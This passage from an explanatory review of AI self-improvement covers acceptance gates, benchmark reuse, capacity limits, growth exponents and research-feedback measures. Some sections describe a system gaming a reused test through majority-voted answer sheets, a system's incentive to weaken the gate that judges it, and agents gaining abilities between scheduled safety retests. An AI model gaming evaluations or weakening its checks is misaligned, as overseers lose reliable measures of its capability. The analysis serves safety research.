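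In one of their simulations, a system tuned a numerical method over 40 rounds. A quick check on eight items let at least one non-improvement through in 76.5% of runs. The full gate let none through in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A looser gate, which allowed a 5% chance of error on every test, also made no mistakes there and used fewer comparisons than the full gate. In another set of simulations, the full gate made fewer mistakes than the looser one but ended with lower scores, because it rejected more real improvements. Someone who wants to slow self-improvement may not mind this, but a developer would have a constant reason to loosen the gate.

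### Why a used test stops working

These calculations assume that the test items are fresh. A system that learns its score on a test can exploit that result without improving.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the system knows nothing about the subject. It submits 200 random answer sheets and sees each score. Most are slightly above or below 50%. It flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. The combined sheet scores about 64%, which is 14 points better than guessing and exceeds the 12.3-point margin in the table. The system would still score 50% on new questions. The gate would accept the change, and the supposedly non-decreasing number would rise because of noise.

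Drawing items at random from the same pool doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues show that fresh random draws give a valid test of accuracy on that pool even if items repeat. But the combined answer sheet really is more accurate on the pool, and the test doesn't measure accuracy on other questions.

Real loops can go wrong without a deliberate trick. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models revise their own instructions for school mathematics problems and keep any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. No large improvement was available, yet the models accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

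ZayxShawn proposes a gate that works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It looks only at problems that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The stake grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the same experiments, it accepted fewer than one revision per run on average.

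The 5% applies to each decision, so over a run of 100 useless proposals, the gate could wrongly accept five on average. The bets are fair only if the proposals don't exploit earlier results on the same problems. ZayxShawn treats this condition as something to check by experiment, and the experiments covered small models over a few runs each.

A more permissive approach is to limit the share of bad changes among those accepted. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a gate called TRUST, which also raises the standard of evidence for reused items. Across three benchmarks and two models, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a keep-if-higher rule did not improve the system, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 4.96 points under the keep-if-higher rule and 0.05 under TRUST. Final scores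 were also higher under TRUST than under the stricter statistical gates tested alongside it.

As the basis for a limit, the guarantee is weaker than those figures suggest. It allows some bad changes through and ignores losses smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, twenty accepted changes that each lowered the score by 0.9 points would lower it by 18 points in total without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of decline "bio-creep". The correction for reused items also assumes an upper bound on how much reuse inflates the scores.

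### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues allow the developer to reuse one test set indefinitely by restricting what the system may become. Their Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these conditions:

- On validation data, the new version's error is lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$.
- The new version belongs to a family of predictors that the developer fixed before seeing the validation data, and the family's capacity is at most $K$.

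Here $\varepsilon$ is large enough that, with high probability, measured error differs from true error by at most $\varepsilon$ for every member of the family at once. When this bound holds, the new version's true error is at most its measured error plus $\varepsilon$, and the old version's true error is at least its measured error minus $\varepsilon$. So if measured error falls by $2\varepsilon+\tau$, true error falls by at least $\tau$. The bound covers every version the system could propose, so the system can choose its proposals in any way, including by using earlier results.

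Capacity here means the family's flexibility. A standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, since no cutoff can label a lower number yes and a higher one no. The family of all possible answer sheets has no finite VC dimension if the supply of questions is unlimited, so the capacity condition excludes the voting trick. Capacity differs from capability, though, and capping $K$ doesn't limit how well a system performs, because a single cutoff could be right every time.

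The required margin grows with the size of the family. Suppose a system with frozen weights can change only a prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, Hoeffding's inequality applied to all the prompts at once shows that about 23 million items are enough for a $2\varepsilon$ of one point, with a 5% chance of error. Running 100 separate tests on fresh items would take a comparable number, 15 million, but the developer can reuse the 23 million items for as many tests as it likes. If the system can instead change a billion 16-bit weights freely, the same calculation gives about 220 trillion items.

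Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the union of all the families that a system could reach by modifying itself. With enough examples, whatever their distribution, a learner can be guaranteed to come close to the best predictor in this union if and only if the union has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family's VC dimension separately isn't enough. A family with one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move through an unlimited number of such families might be able to reach every possible answer sheet.

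One direction of the proof uses the fact that, when the VC dimension is finite, measured errors approach true errors across the whole union as the sample grows. For the other direction, suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any sample size $m$, there are $2m$ examples that predictors in the union can label in every possible way. If the true labels are random coin flips, the $m$ examples the learner sees carry no information about the rest, so it will get about half of those wrong, even though some predictor in the union gets them all right.

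This means that no guarantee for a system with unlimited capacity can hold for every possible distribution of data, though such a system won't necessarily get worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case theory predicts, but they reply that this can't be counted on to continue when a system keeps enlarging itself on limited evidence. That is a fair argument for caution, but it leaves developers with a choice between a cap so tight that it rules out most useful changes and a looser one with no practical guarantee.

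The results also assume that the training and validation examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is doubtful for a self-improving system. As a coding agent gets better, people give it harder jobs, so a gate that still uses last year's jobs certifies improvement on work that now matters less. Wang and colleagues state that changing or interactive data would need different mathematical tools. The system must also be unable to alter the gate, since rewarding it for higher scores would otherwise give it an incentive to weaken the gate. A second gate guarding the first would need the same protection.

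### Repairs and losses

A developer usually proposes a change because the system failed at something. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, treat gains on failed tasks separately from changes on tasks that used to go well. They study systems that keep the model fixed and modify the harness, another word for the scaffold. If $Z$ is the current failure rate, $L$ is what better results on failed tasks add to the overall average, and $\delta$ is the largest average change allowed on previously successful tasks, then the overall gain is at least

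$$L-(1-Z)\delta.$$

Suppose a system fails 30% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of up to 5 points on the rest. Those changes could lower the overall average by up to 3.5 points, so the average score on the failed tasks must rise by more than 11.7 points to guarantee an overall gain. If it rises by 20, the overall average rises by at least 2.5.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a statistical rule, which they also call Two-Gate, although it has no cap on capacity. It checks that the gain on failures is large enough and the change on successes is small enough, allowing for measurement error. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they need fresh comparison data after each accepted change.

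The rule stops working near the top of the scale. It always counts the full $\delta$ as lost, and repairing the few remaining failures can't make up for that. For example, if tasks are pass/fail, $\delta$ is 5 points and measurement error takes up another 5, the rule can't approve anything once the system succeeds about 90.5% of the time. The developer can't use the rule to certify improvements beyond that point, even though the system can still improve. A second rule, based on measurements of the actual losses, can go further, but Cai and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

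The test of this approach used DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating changes produced 288 proposals. In repeated tests on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for gains and losses, but only two passed the gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each decision. Some of that third were probably lucky, since the repeated tests were noisy too, but further runs confirmed that at least one rejected change was a real improvement. Its measured gain on failed tasks was 14.6 points, but it was rejected because the lower confidence limit was 3.8 and the rule required 5. A system can therefore seem to have stopped improving when the gate merely has too few validation tasks.

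### What an average lets through

All of these statistical gates protect an average, which can rise while scores on individual tasks fall, as in the earlier three-task table. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared AI research agents with and without experience from earlier attempts. For the model Kimi, experience raised the score on 17 of 32 tasks and lowered it on 10, but the average fell very slightly.

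A gate could require evidence that no task has got noticeably worse. With the error allowance of 0.0005 used above, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 6,100 items per task, even if the measured score stays level. For 50 tasks, each proposed change would need about 300,000 items. As with separate caps, checking many tasks would cause false alarms unless the gate used still more items. Small permitted losses could again add up over many rounds.

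Without any gate, losses can be large. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models documents in which experts explain how to do certain jobs. They asked each model to find problems and improve the text thirty times in a row, without giving it any test results. When agents then used the documents, their average pass rate on 87 practical tasks was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after thirty. Every agent did worse. On a logic test, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no document.

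To find out what the rewrites had lost, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten documents of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten documents remained, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost points that appeared in none of the ten recovered most of the lost pass rate on the practical tasks. The models had mainly dropped expert knowledge that they would not have supplied themselves. A gate can detect this kind of loss only if its test includes tasks that depend on that knowledge.

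Loops that can run tests seem to do less damage. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, a coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. Most later rounds left the code unchanged, and at most 2.9% made it worse. The agent revised its work, not itself, so this is only indirect evidence about self-improvement.

Useful changes also become rarer. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) followed 42 runs of up to ten rounds. About 23% of proposals in the first four rounds set a new best validation score, compared with about 8% in later rounds. Yet six of the eleven evolved skills in the final selection first appeared in rounds 6 to 9. As good proposals become rarer, mistakes will make up a larger share of the changes that pass a fallible test, so a developer who keeps going needs stricter tests in later rounds.

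### Keeping the old versions

A developer can keep every version of a system instead of replacing the current one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that edits its own software, archives its versions in a family tree and tends to choose high-scoring ones as parents for new versions. A bad change then does little harm, because the system can return to an earlier branch. As with any best-so-far measure, the true ability of the best version in the archive never falls, but noisy scores may lead the developer to pick the wrong version.

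Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested whether a version's own score predicts how good its descendants will be. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA, they correlated the score each system used to choose parents with the best score later reached by any descendant. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 on two programming benchmarks, so a version's current score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

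Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, pools the test results of a version and all its descendants. Suppose one version passes 30 of 60 tests and its two descendants pass 24 each, while another passes 24 and its descendants pass 36 and 39. The first version has the better score, but it and its descendants together pass only 43% of their tests, compared with 55% for the second group, so the system would usually build on the second version. This pooled score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best later result, even though the researchers excluded the branch containing that result. The advantage is less certain than these correlations suggest, because each system grew its own tree of versions. When every version counts equally, regardless of how many tests it took, the correlation on the first benchmark is 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44.

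In a direct comparison on 60 tasks, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40%. SICA reached 50%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. The gap between the last two is two tasks. A longer run gives better evidence that the improvements are real. After 8,000 evaluations on a 500-task benchmark, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the final agent solved 40.1% and the original 34.8%, so most of the gain carried over despite heavy reuse of the first benchmark.

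These results make a strict gate less attractive to developers, because a version that scores lower today may lead to better ones later. They also make it harder to set a limit. A cap on the current score can pass a mediocre version that is unusually good at producing successors, and a score based on descendants is available only once they exist. An archive may also hold a version with a low average score that is exceptionally good at one dangerous task, and a tester who examines only the version in use would miss it.

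## What would a bound on the number say about the system?

A gate can keep a chosen score from falling, and a cap can stop it from rising too far. Some theorists go further by taking a capability number as given, making assumptions about how it grows, and proving that it must stay finite or level off. How much we can learn about the system from such a proof depends on what the number's scale means.

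### Which level counts as infinite

In the growth law $aI^p$ that Jafari and colleagues use, capability explodes if $p$ is above 1 and doesn't if $p$ is at most 1 and $a$ stays bounded. The first section removed an explosion by changing the scale, and a change of scale can also create one. Suppose a system improves steadily, so that $I=t$. Its growth rate is constant, which makes $p$ zero and rules out an explosion. Now relabel every level below 1 as $J=1/(1-I)$. A higher $I$ still gets a higher $J$, but

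$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}=J^2,$$

so $p$ is now 2, and $J$ goes to infinity at $t=1$. The system itself is no different. $J$ simply assigns infinity to the level that $I$ calls 1, and leaves no room for anything better.

A rescaling can create or remove an explosion only by changing which level counts as infinite. A rescaling that gives every finite level of $I$ a finite number and grows without limit, such as $I^2$ or $e^I$, reaches infinity on the same date as $I$. A forecast that capability will "go to infinity" is therefore a forecast that the system will reach a particular level, and it means little until someone describes what a system at that level could do.

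One part of the theory survives every change of scale. If the growth rate at level $I$ is never more than $f(I)$, getting from level $I_0$ to level $c$ takes at least

$$\int_{I_0}^{c}\frac{ds}{f(s)}.$$

With $f(I)=0.1I^2$ and time in years, going from 1 to 5 takes at least 8 years, and going from 1 to infinity takes at least 10. On another scale, $f$ and the levels' numbers change, but the minimum time between the first two levels is still 8 years. Once a tester has fixed a scale and established $f$, the theory gives a minimum warning time between two recognisable levels. Establishing $f$ is the hard part, especially for levels that no system has reached. Even for existing models, the wide intervals around ECI scores make any fitted growth law uncertain.

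The blow-up theorem also needs a correction. It assumes that the growth law holds above some threshold $I_1$, and concludes that a system starting below the threshold will blow up too. But a system that stays below $I_1$ forever satisfies the assumption and never blows up. For a system that starts at 1, with a threshold of 2, $a=0.1$ and $p=2$, the paper's formula gives a blow-up time of −5 years. The theorem is correct if time is measured from when the system reaches the threshold. In this example, the system would then blow up within 5 years of reaching it.

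### Reading the exponent from data

Jafari and colleagues want operators to estimate $p$ from their own records as an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of growth for each 1% change in capability. Adding a constant to the capability scale can change this elasticity, although the paper treats scales that differ only by a constant factor or an added constant as equivalent and describes the elasticity as independent of such choices. If $I=e^t$, the speed always equals $I$, so the elasticity is 1. The quantity $I+1$ grows at the same speed but starts at 2 instead of 1, so its elasticity at $t=0$ is 2.

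The discrepancy fades as $I$ becomes large, so the long-run theorems still hold, but a test on present data may be invalid. The paper's own unit sets capability to zero at a reference date, which forces the elasticity towards zero near that date. For example, the quantity $1/(1-t)$ blows up at $t=1$, and its elasticity is 2 from the start. If we subtract 1 so that the quantity starts at zero, its elasticity also starts at zero and doesn't exceed 1 until $t=0.5$, so the test gives no warning until half the time before the blow-up has passed.

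One version of the test also puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Its null hypothesis is $p\le 1$, and it certifies that no explosion will happen if the data fail to reject this and a separate physical bound on growth holds. An estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.4 would pass, because the lower end of the one-sided 95% range is 0.84, and noisier data would make passing easier. Elsewhere the paper correctly requires the upper end of the range to be at most 1.

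The recommended unit also has a ceiling, because it measures how far losses have fallen towards fixed floors. If losses were typically 20 times their floors at the reference date, capability can never exceed $\ln 20$, or about 3. Using the negative logarithm of the loss minus its floor would remove the ceiling, since this goes to infinity as the loss approaches the floor. But then a perfect result on a single task in the test set, even one as simple as noughts and crosses, would make the whole average infinite.

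### What physical limits can cap

Physics gives firmer bounds, but they limit computation rather than capability. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At room temperature, a facility that uses 100 megawatts can erase at most about $3.5\times10^{28}$ bits per second, whatever software it runs. To turn this into a limit on capability, Jafari and colleagues multiply it by the most capability a system can gain per erased bit. That figure doesn't follow from any law of physics, and a self-improving system that finds better algorithms would probably raise it.

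The theorem then bounds growth by $\Phi(I)\,\phi(t)$, where $\phi$ is the processing that the facility can supply and $\Phi$ is the additional effect of capability itself. A limit on power caps only $\phi$. The proof also requires $\Phi$ to grow no faster than roughly in proportion to $I$, since $\Phi(I)=I^2$ allows an explosion even at constant power. In the relabelling example, $\Phi$ is constant on the first scale and $J^2$ on the second, so for the same system in the same facility, the theorem rules out an explosion only on the first scale.

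With the scale fixed, the framework can still help show where the feedback comes from. Jafari and colleagues write the total exponent as a sum of contributions from algorithms and resources. Suppose better algorithms contribute 0.7 and the extra computing that a more capable system attracts contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. If chip factories can't expand, the 0.5 drops to zero and the total falls to 0.7. If algorithms alone contributed 1.1, freezing the supply of chips would slow growth, but the exponent would stay above 1.

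### Ceilings that stay put and ceilings that move

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* replaces the question of infinite growth with a simpler one, whether improvements must shrink. They must shrink under a fixed ceiling, because the total gains can't exceed the distance to it. If a system keeps gaining at least some fixed amount every round, it eventually passes any fixed ceiling. The paper calls this a "stationarity dichotomy". A moving ceiling permits sustained gains but doesn't ensure them. For example, if the ceiling rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on towards 2, the gains still have to shrink.

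The paper links the ceiling to the set of edits that an agent can reach. An agent that only retries has a fixed set, while one that builds new tools may enlarge its set. But the paper scores quality from 0 to 1, so gains on that scale must shrink even if the set of edits grows forever. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that its proof depends on a bounded score, and it gives only informal reasons to expect levelling off without one. Removing the limit removes a guarantee but doesn't make unlimited improvement certain, as with the capacity theorem of Wang and colleagues.

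The paper assumes that a system with a frozen model and a changeable scaffold can extend its reach by rewriting the scaffold, but that no scaffold the model builds can exceed some best quality $V^*$. The system then levels off at or below $V^*$. In the paper's example, an unreliable test holds up a coding agent, so the agent writes a script that isolates the test and uses that script in every later round. The agent can then check patches that it couldn't check before, although its weights haven't changed.

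Nobody has measured $V^*$ for any model. A scale from 0 to 1 always has a ceiling of 1, so the assumption adds information only if $V^*$ is below 1. A system that scores 0.40 today might have a ceiling of 0.45 or 0.95, and we can't tell which from that score.

The paper's data are consistent with levelling off but don't identify the cause. In the experiment with 55 software bugs, the average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.033 for a weaker model and from 0.156 to 0.029 for a stronger one. Part of this decline is expected, because solved bugs add zeros to the average and the remaining bugs are harder. In 401 programming sessions with AI at one company, the amount of code changed usually fell from one saved change to the next, but it declined in the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools.

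The paper proposes, but does not run, a better experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold. One version of the agent would have no tools, another could run tests, a third could also search code, and a fourth could write tools and keep them for later rounds. Researchers would record what share of a fixed set of tasks each version solves within many attempts. If only the fourth version kept solving new tasks during a run, that would be evidence that a scaffold can raise the ceiling without changing the model.

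### Does the system level off, or only the score?

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer with a small fixed budget will catch up with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the effective computing power behind each developer's models grows, though at different speeds. On any metric that has an upper bound and never falls as effective computing power rises, both developers approach the same limit and the gap between them closes, however large the difference in spending.

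Models can get closer together on one metric while moving further apart on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step has a 50% chance of completing about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps.

| | Error per step, fixed budget | Error per step, growing budget | Gap in accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% chance |
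|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 69 and 693 |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.099 points | 693 and about 69,300 |

The cheaper model has almost caught up in accuracy per step, but has gone from 10 times behind to 100 times behind in the length of task it can finish. Fogelson and colleagues find similar pairs of metrics elsewhere. A chess program's win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, but its underlying strength rating can keep rising. A program 99 times as strong as its opponent wins 99% of games, and one 999 times as strong wins 99.9%. For well-behaved metrics with no upper bound, the gap closes only if the metric grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

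The result assumes that all models lie on one curve relating compute to performance. It also assumes that the curve never falls, because a developer can discard a new model that performs worse and keep the old one. The curve is therefore a running maximum again, and the theorem describes the best model a developer has available, which may not be the latest.

A bounded score can level off even if the system keeps improving. But a plateau is evidence about the system if it occurs well below the maximum, on tasks that people can do, or on a scale that could have kept rising.

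Which scale to use depends on the harm. If the danger is that a model guides a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, what matters is whether it succeeds. Fogelson and colleagues warn that cheap models may eventually cross the same threshold as expensive ones. If the danger instead grows with the number of targets an attacker can hit, the measure has no natural ceiling. A bounded safety score can also mislead. If a model's rate of misbehaviour halves each year while the damage per incident triples, the expected damage grows by half each year even though the score improves.

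Real limits do exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists limits on intelligence itself, on the intelligence obtainable from given resources, and on the current type of algorithm, and argues that an explosion could stop far below the best possible intelligence. It suggests adding a brake to a growth law $f(A)$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=f(A)-\frac{f(A)^2}{K}.$$

With $f(A)=A^2$ and $K=10{,}000$, growth stops at $A=100$. At $A=10$, the brake slows growth by only 1%, too little for any existing capability test to detect. To a tester, growth would look like an unlimited explosion until the system was fairly close to its ceiling.

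### Where the system ends

A frozen model's ceiling is informative only if the rest of the system can't create a better model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* discusses SEAL, a method in which a model writes training data to update its own weights. Such a system can raise its own ceiling, although SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated. A scaffold could also train a separate successor and leave the original weights unchanged. If the successor counts as one of the model's tools, $V^*$ includes everything the successor can do and may be enormous. Otherwise, the bound on the original system doesn't apply to the successor.

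Other limits also depend on the boundary. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an argument by Zenil that language models can't improve without end by training on their own output, unless they also build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. Many practical systems do receive such information, because they run programs, read documents or carry out experiments, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

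Adding agents complicates the boundary further. On a single problem, choosing the best of several agents' answers can't beat the best answer any of them could give, although it may find that answer sooner. Across many problems, a team can beat every member, as the arithmetic and biology example showed. Voting can have the same effect. If three agents each fail on a different third of the tasks, each scores 67% and complies with an individual cap of 70%, but two of the three are right on any given task, so the majority scores 100%.

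Real agents may be too alike for this to work. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* tested 30 agents based on two models from one company and found some tasks that none of them solved. Majority voting failed on 42% of tasks, while a single agent failed on 36% on average, but this difference could be due to chance. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the paper didn't test any.

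A limit also needs a rule for when to retest the system. According to the paper, Anthropic's safety framework ties new assessments to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements, and Google DeepMind's ties them to the end of a post-training run. An agent that rewrites its tools between those events could gain abilities without triggering a new test. OpenAI's framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, but leaves room for judgement about which ones qualify. The paper recommends that auditors track whether the scaffold is expanding itself, as well as whether anyone has changed the weights.

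### Improvement per unit of resource

Some measures describe only the current rate of improvement, without claiming that it continues forever or reaches a final ceiling. For the ten-axis index discussed earlier, Chojecki defines a self-improvement coefficient $\kappa$ as the capability gained per unit of resources used. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a procedure for estimating it. A tester scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks, lets it improve itself on a set budget, such as a billion tokens, scores it again, and divides the gain by the budget. The tester can also estimate $\kappa$ for a group of models that generate and judge answers together by treating the group as one agent.

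Suppose the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 with the first billion tokens and to 0.69 with the second. Then $\kappa$ has halved, from 0.06 to 0.03. If the developer has meanwhile gone from using one billion tokens a month to three billion, the score is still rising faster, at 0.09 a month instead of 0.06. Separating efficiency from token use helps a regulator see which is driving progress. But the estimates are noisy. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.01, the change in $\kappa$ has a standard error of about 0.024, so the fall of 0.03 could easily be chance.

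The limits of the battery also limit the coefficient. $\kappa$ can fall while the proportional improvement stays the same, as in the earlier example of a failure rate that keeps halving. Chojecki would require a candidate for general intelligence to show a positive $\kappa$ on every kind of battery. A system with a perfect score on any of them would not qualify, because it has no room to improve. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a narrower claim, treating a positive $\kappa$ as progress on one particular battery.

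Chojecki also derives a condition under which a small training step should raise the score:

$$\rho>\frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2+\frac{1}{S_G}+\frac{1}{S_V}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ describes how well the system's internal grading agrees with the real score, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L$ limits how sharply the score's slope can change. $S_G$ and $S_V$ are the signal-to-noise ratios of the system's attempts and of its grading. With $\rho=1$, $\eta L=0.5$ and both ratios at 1, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the expected score rises. If both ratios drop to 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 1.25 and a rise is no longer guaranteed, but halving the step restores the guarantee. The derivation ignores systematic errors in grading, which matter most when a model judges its own work. The condition also covers only one step, and $\rho$ may decline as the system learns to exploit its grader.

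### Research cost and recursive gain

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines the system as a whole research operation, including its people and computers. Its measure, $x$, takes the logarithm of how many times cheaper each task in a fixed set of research tasks has become, then averages across the tasks, holding prices and the standard of quality fixed. If two tasks that each cost \$100 now cost \$50 and \$25, $x$ is $(\ln 2+\ln 4)/2$, or about 1.04, which corresponds to a typical 2.8-fold fall in cost.

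This number is easy to interpret and can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%. Because people are part of the operation, a task that AI can't do alone still has a finite cost. But a task that nobody could do at the start has no starting cost, so $x$ can't be used to measure the first success. The definition also uses the lowest possible cost, but testers can find only the lowest cost among the methods they try. Burtsev therefore describes $x$ as a local measure of research capability, not a universal scale of intelligence.

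Burtsev then asks whether a small gain in $x$ leads to larger gains in later development cycles. The answer depends on

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma},$$

where $a$ is how strongly a gain in research capability raises later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and integration, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With $a=3$, $\chi=0.5$ and $\sigma=2$, $R$ is 0.75 and the effects of a gain die away. If a better development process raises $\chi$ to 0.8, $R$ becomes 1.2 and they grow, even if the AI models are no more capable than before. Conversely, a company can progress quickly with $R$ below 1 by spending heavily.

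Whether $R$ exceeds 1 still depends on the scale. If baseline research effort is constant and improvements feed back without delay, $R$ exceeds 1 exactly when $x$ is accelerating. Suppose $x$ rises by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in three successive years. Its growth is slowing, so $R$ is below 1. But the amount of work a dollar buys rises by 0.65, 0.81 and 0.86 times its original level, so on that scale growth is accelerating and $R$ would be above 1. The logarithm of cost is a sensible scale for research productivity, but anyone who sets a limit on $R$ has to justify choosing it.

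The delay before improvements feed back into research also limits growth. If this delay is $\tau$, the effects of a small gain can grow at a rate of at most $\ln R/\tau$, however much computing the company adds. With $R=2$ and a delay of six months, the effects can double at most once every six months. Lengthening the delay to a year would halve the maximum rate without changing $R$. The waiting period that Amodei suggested before developers use a new model for AI research would work this way.

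An industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it would be below it alone. Suppose two companies each have an $R$ of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from every unit of progress at the other, through published research or shared tools. If both start with a gain of 1, both gain 1.1 in the next cycle. Their gains grow with each cycle, whereas either company's gains would shrink on its own.

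Burtsev's simulations show how little the theory can predict without measurements. They use a fixed research frontier and place two milestones, labelled artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, at 50% and 80% of the way to it. The time between them is about 53 years with $a=0.5$ and less than half a year with $a=15$. In every case $R$ falls towards zero near the frontier, because progress in the model becomes ever harder there. Burtsev presents the simulations as illustrations, since no direct estimates of $a$ exist.

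In METR's pilot study, people with a newer model matched the work of people with an older one 1.8 times as fast. This measured something close to $a$ for one task and one pair of models. Liu and colleagues caution that even if a system is proven to get better at improving itself over a few generations, this doesn't imply sustained acceleration. To test for that, researchers would have to repeat such studies over many generations and track the time and resources that each generation takes and whether its gains carry over to other fields.
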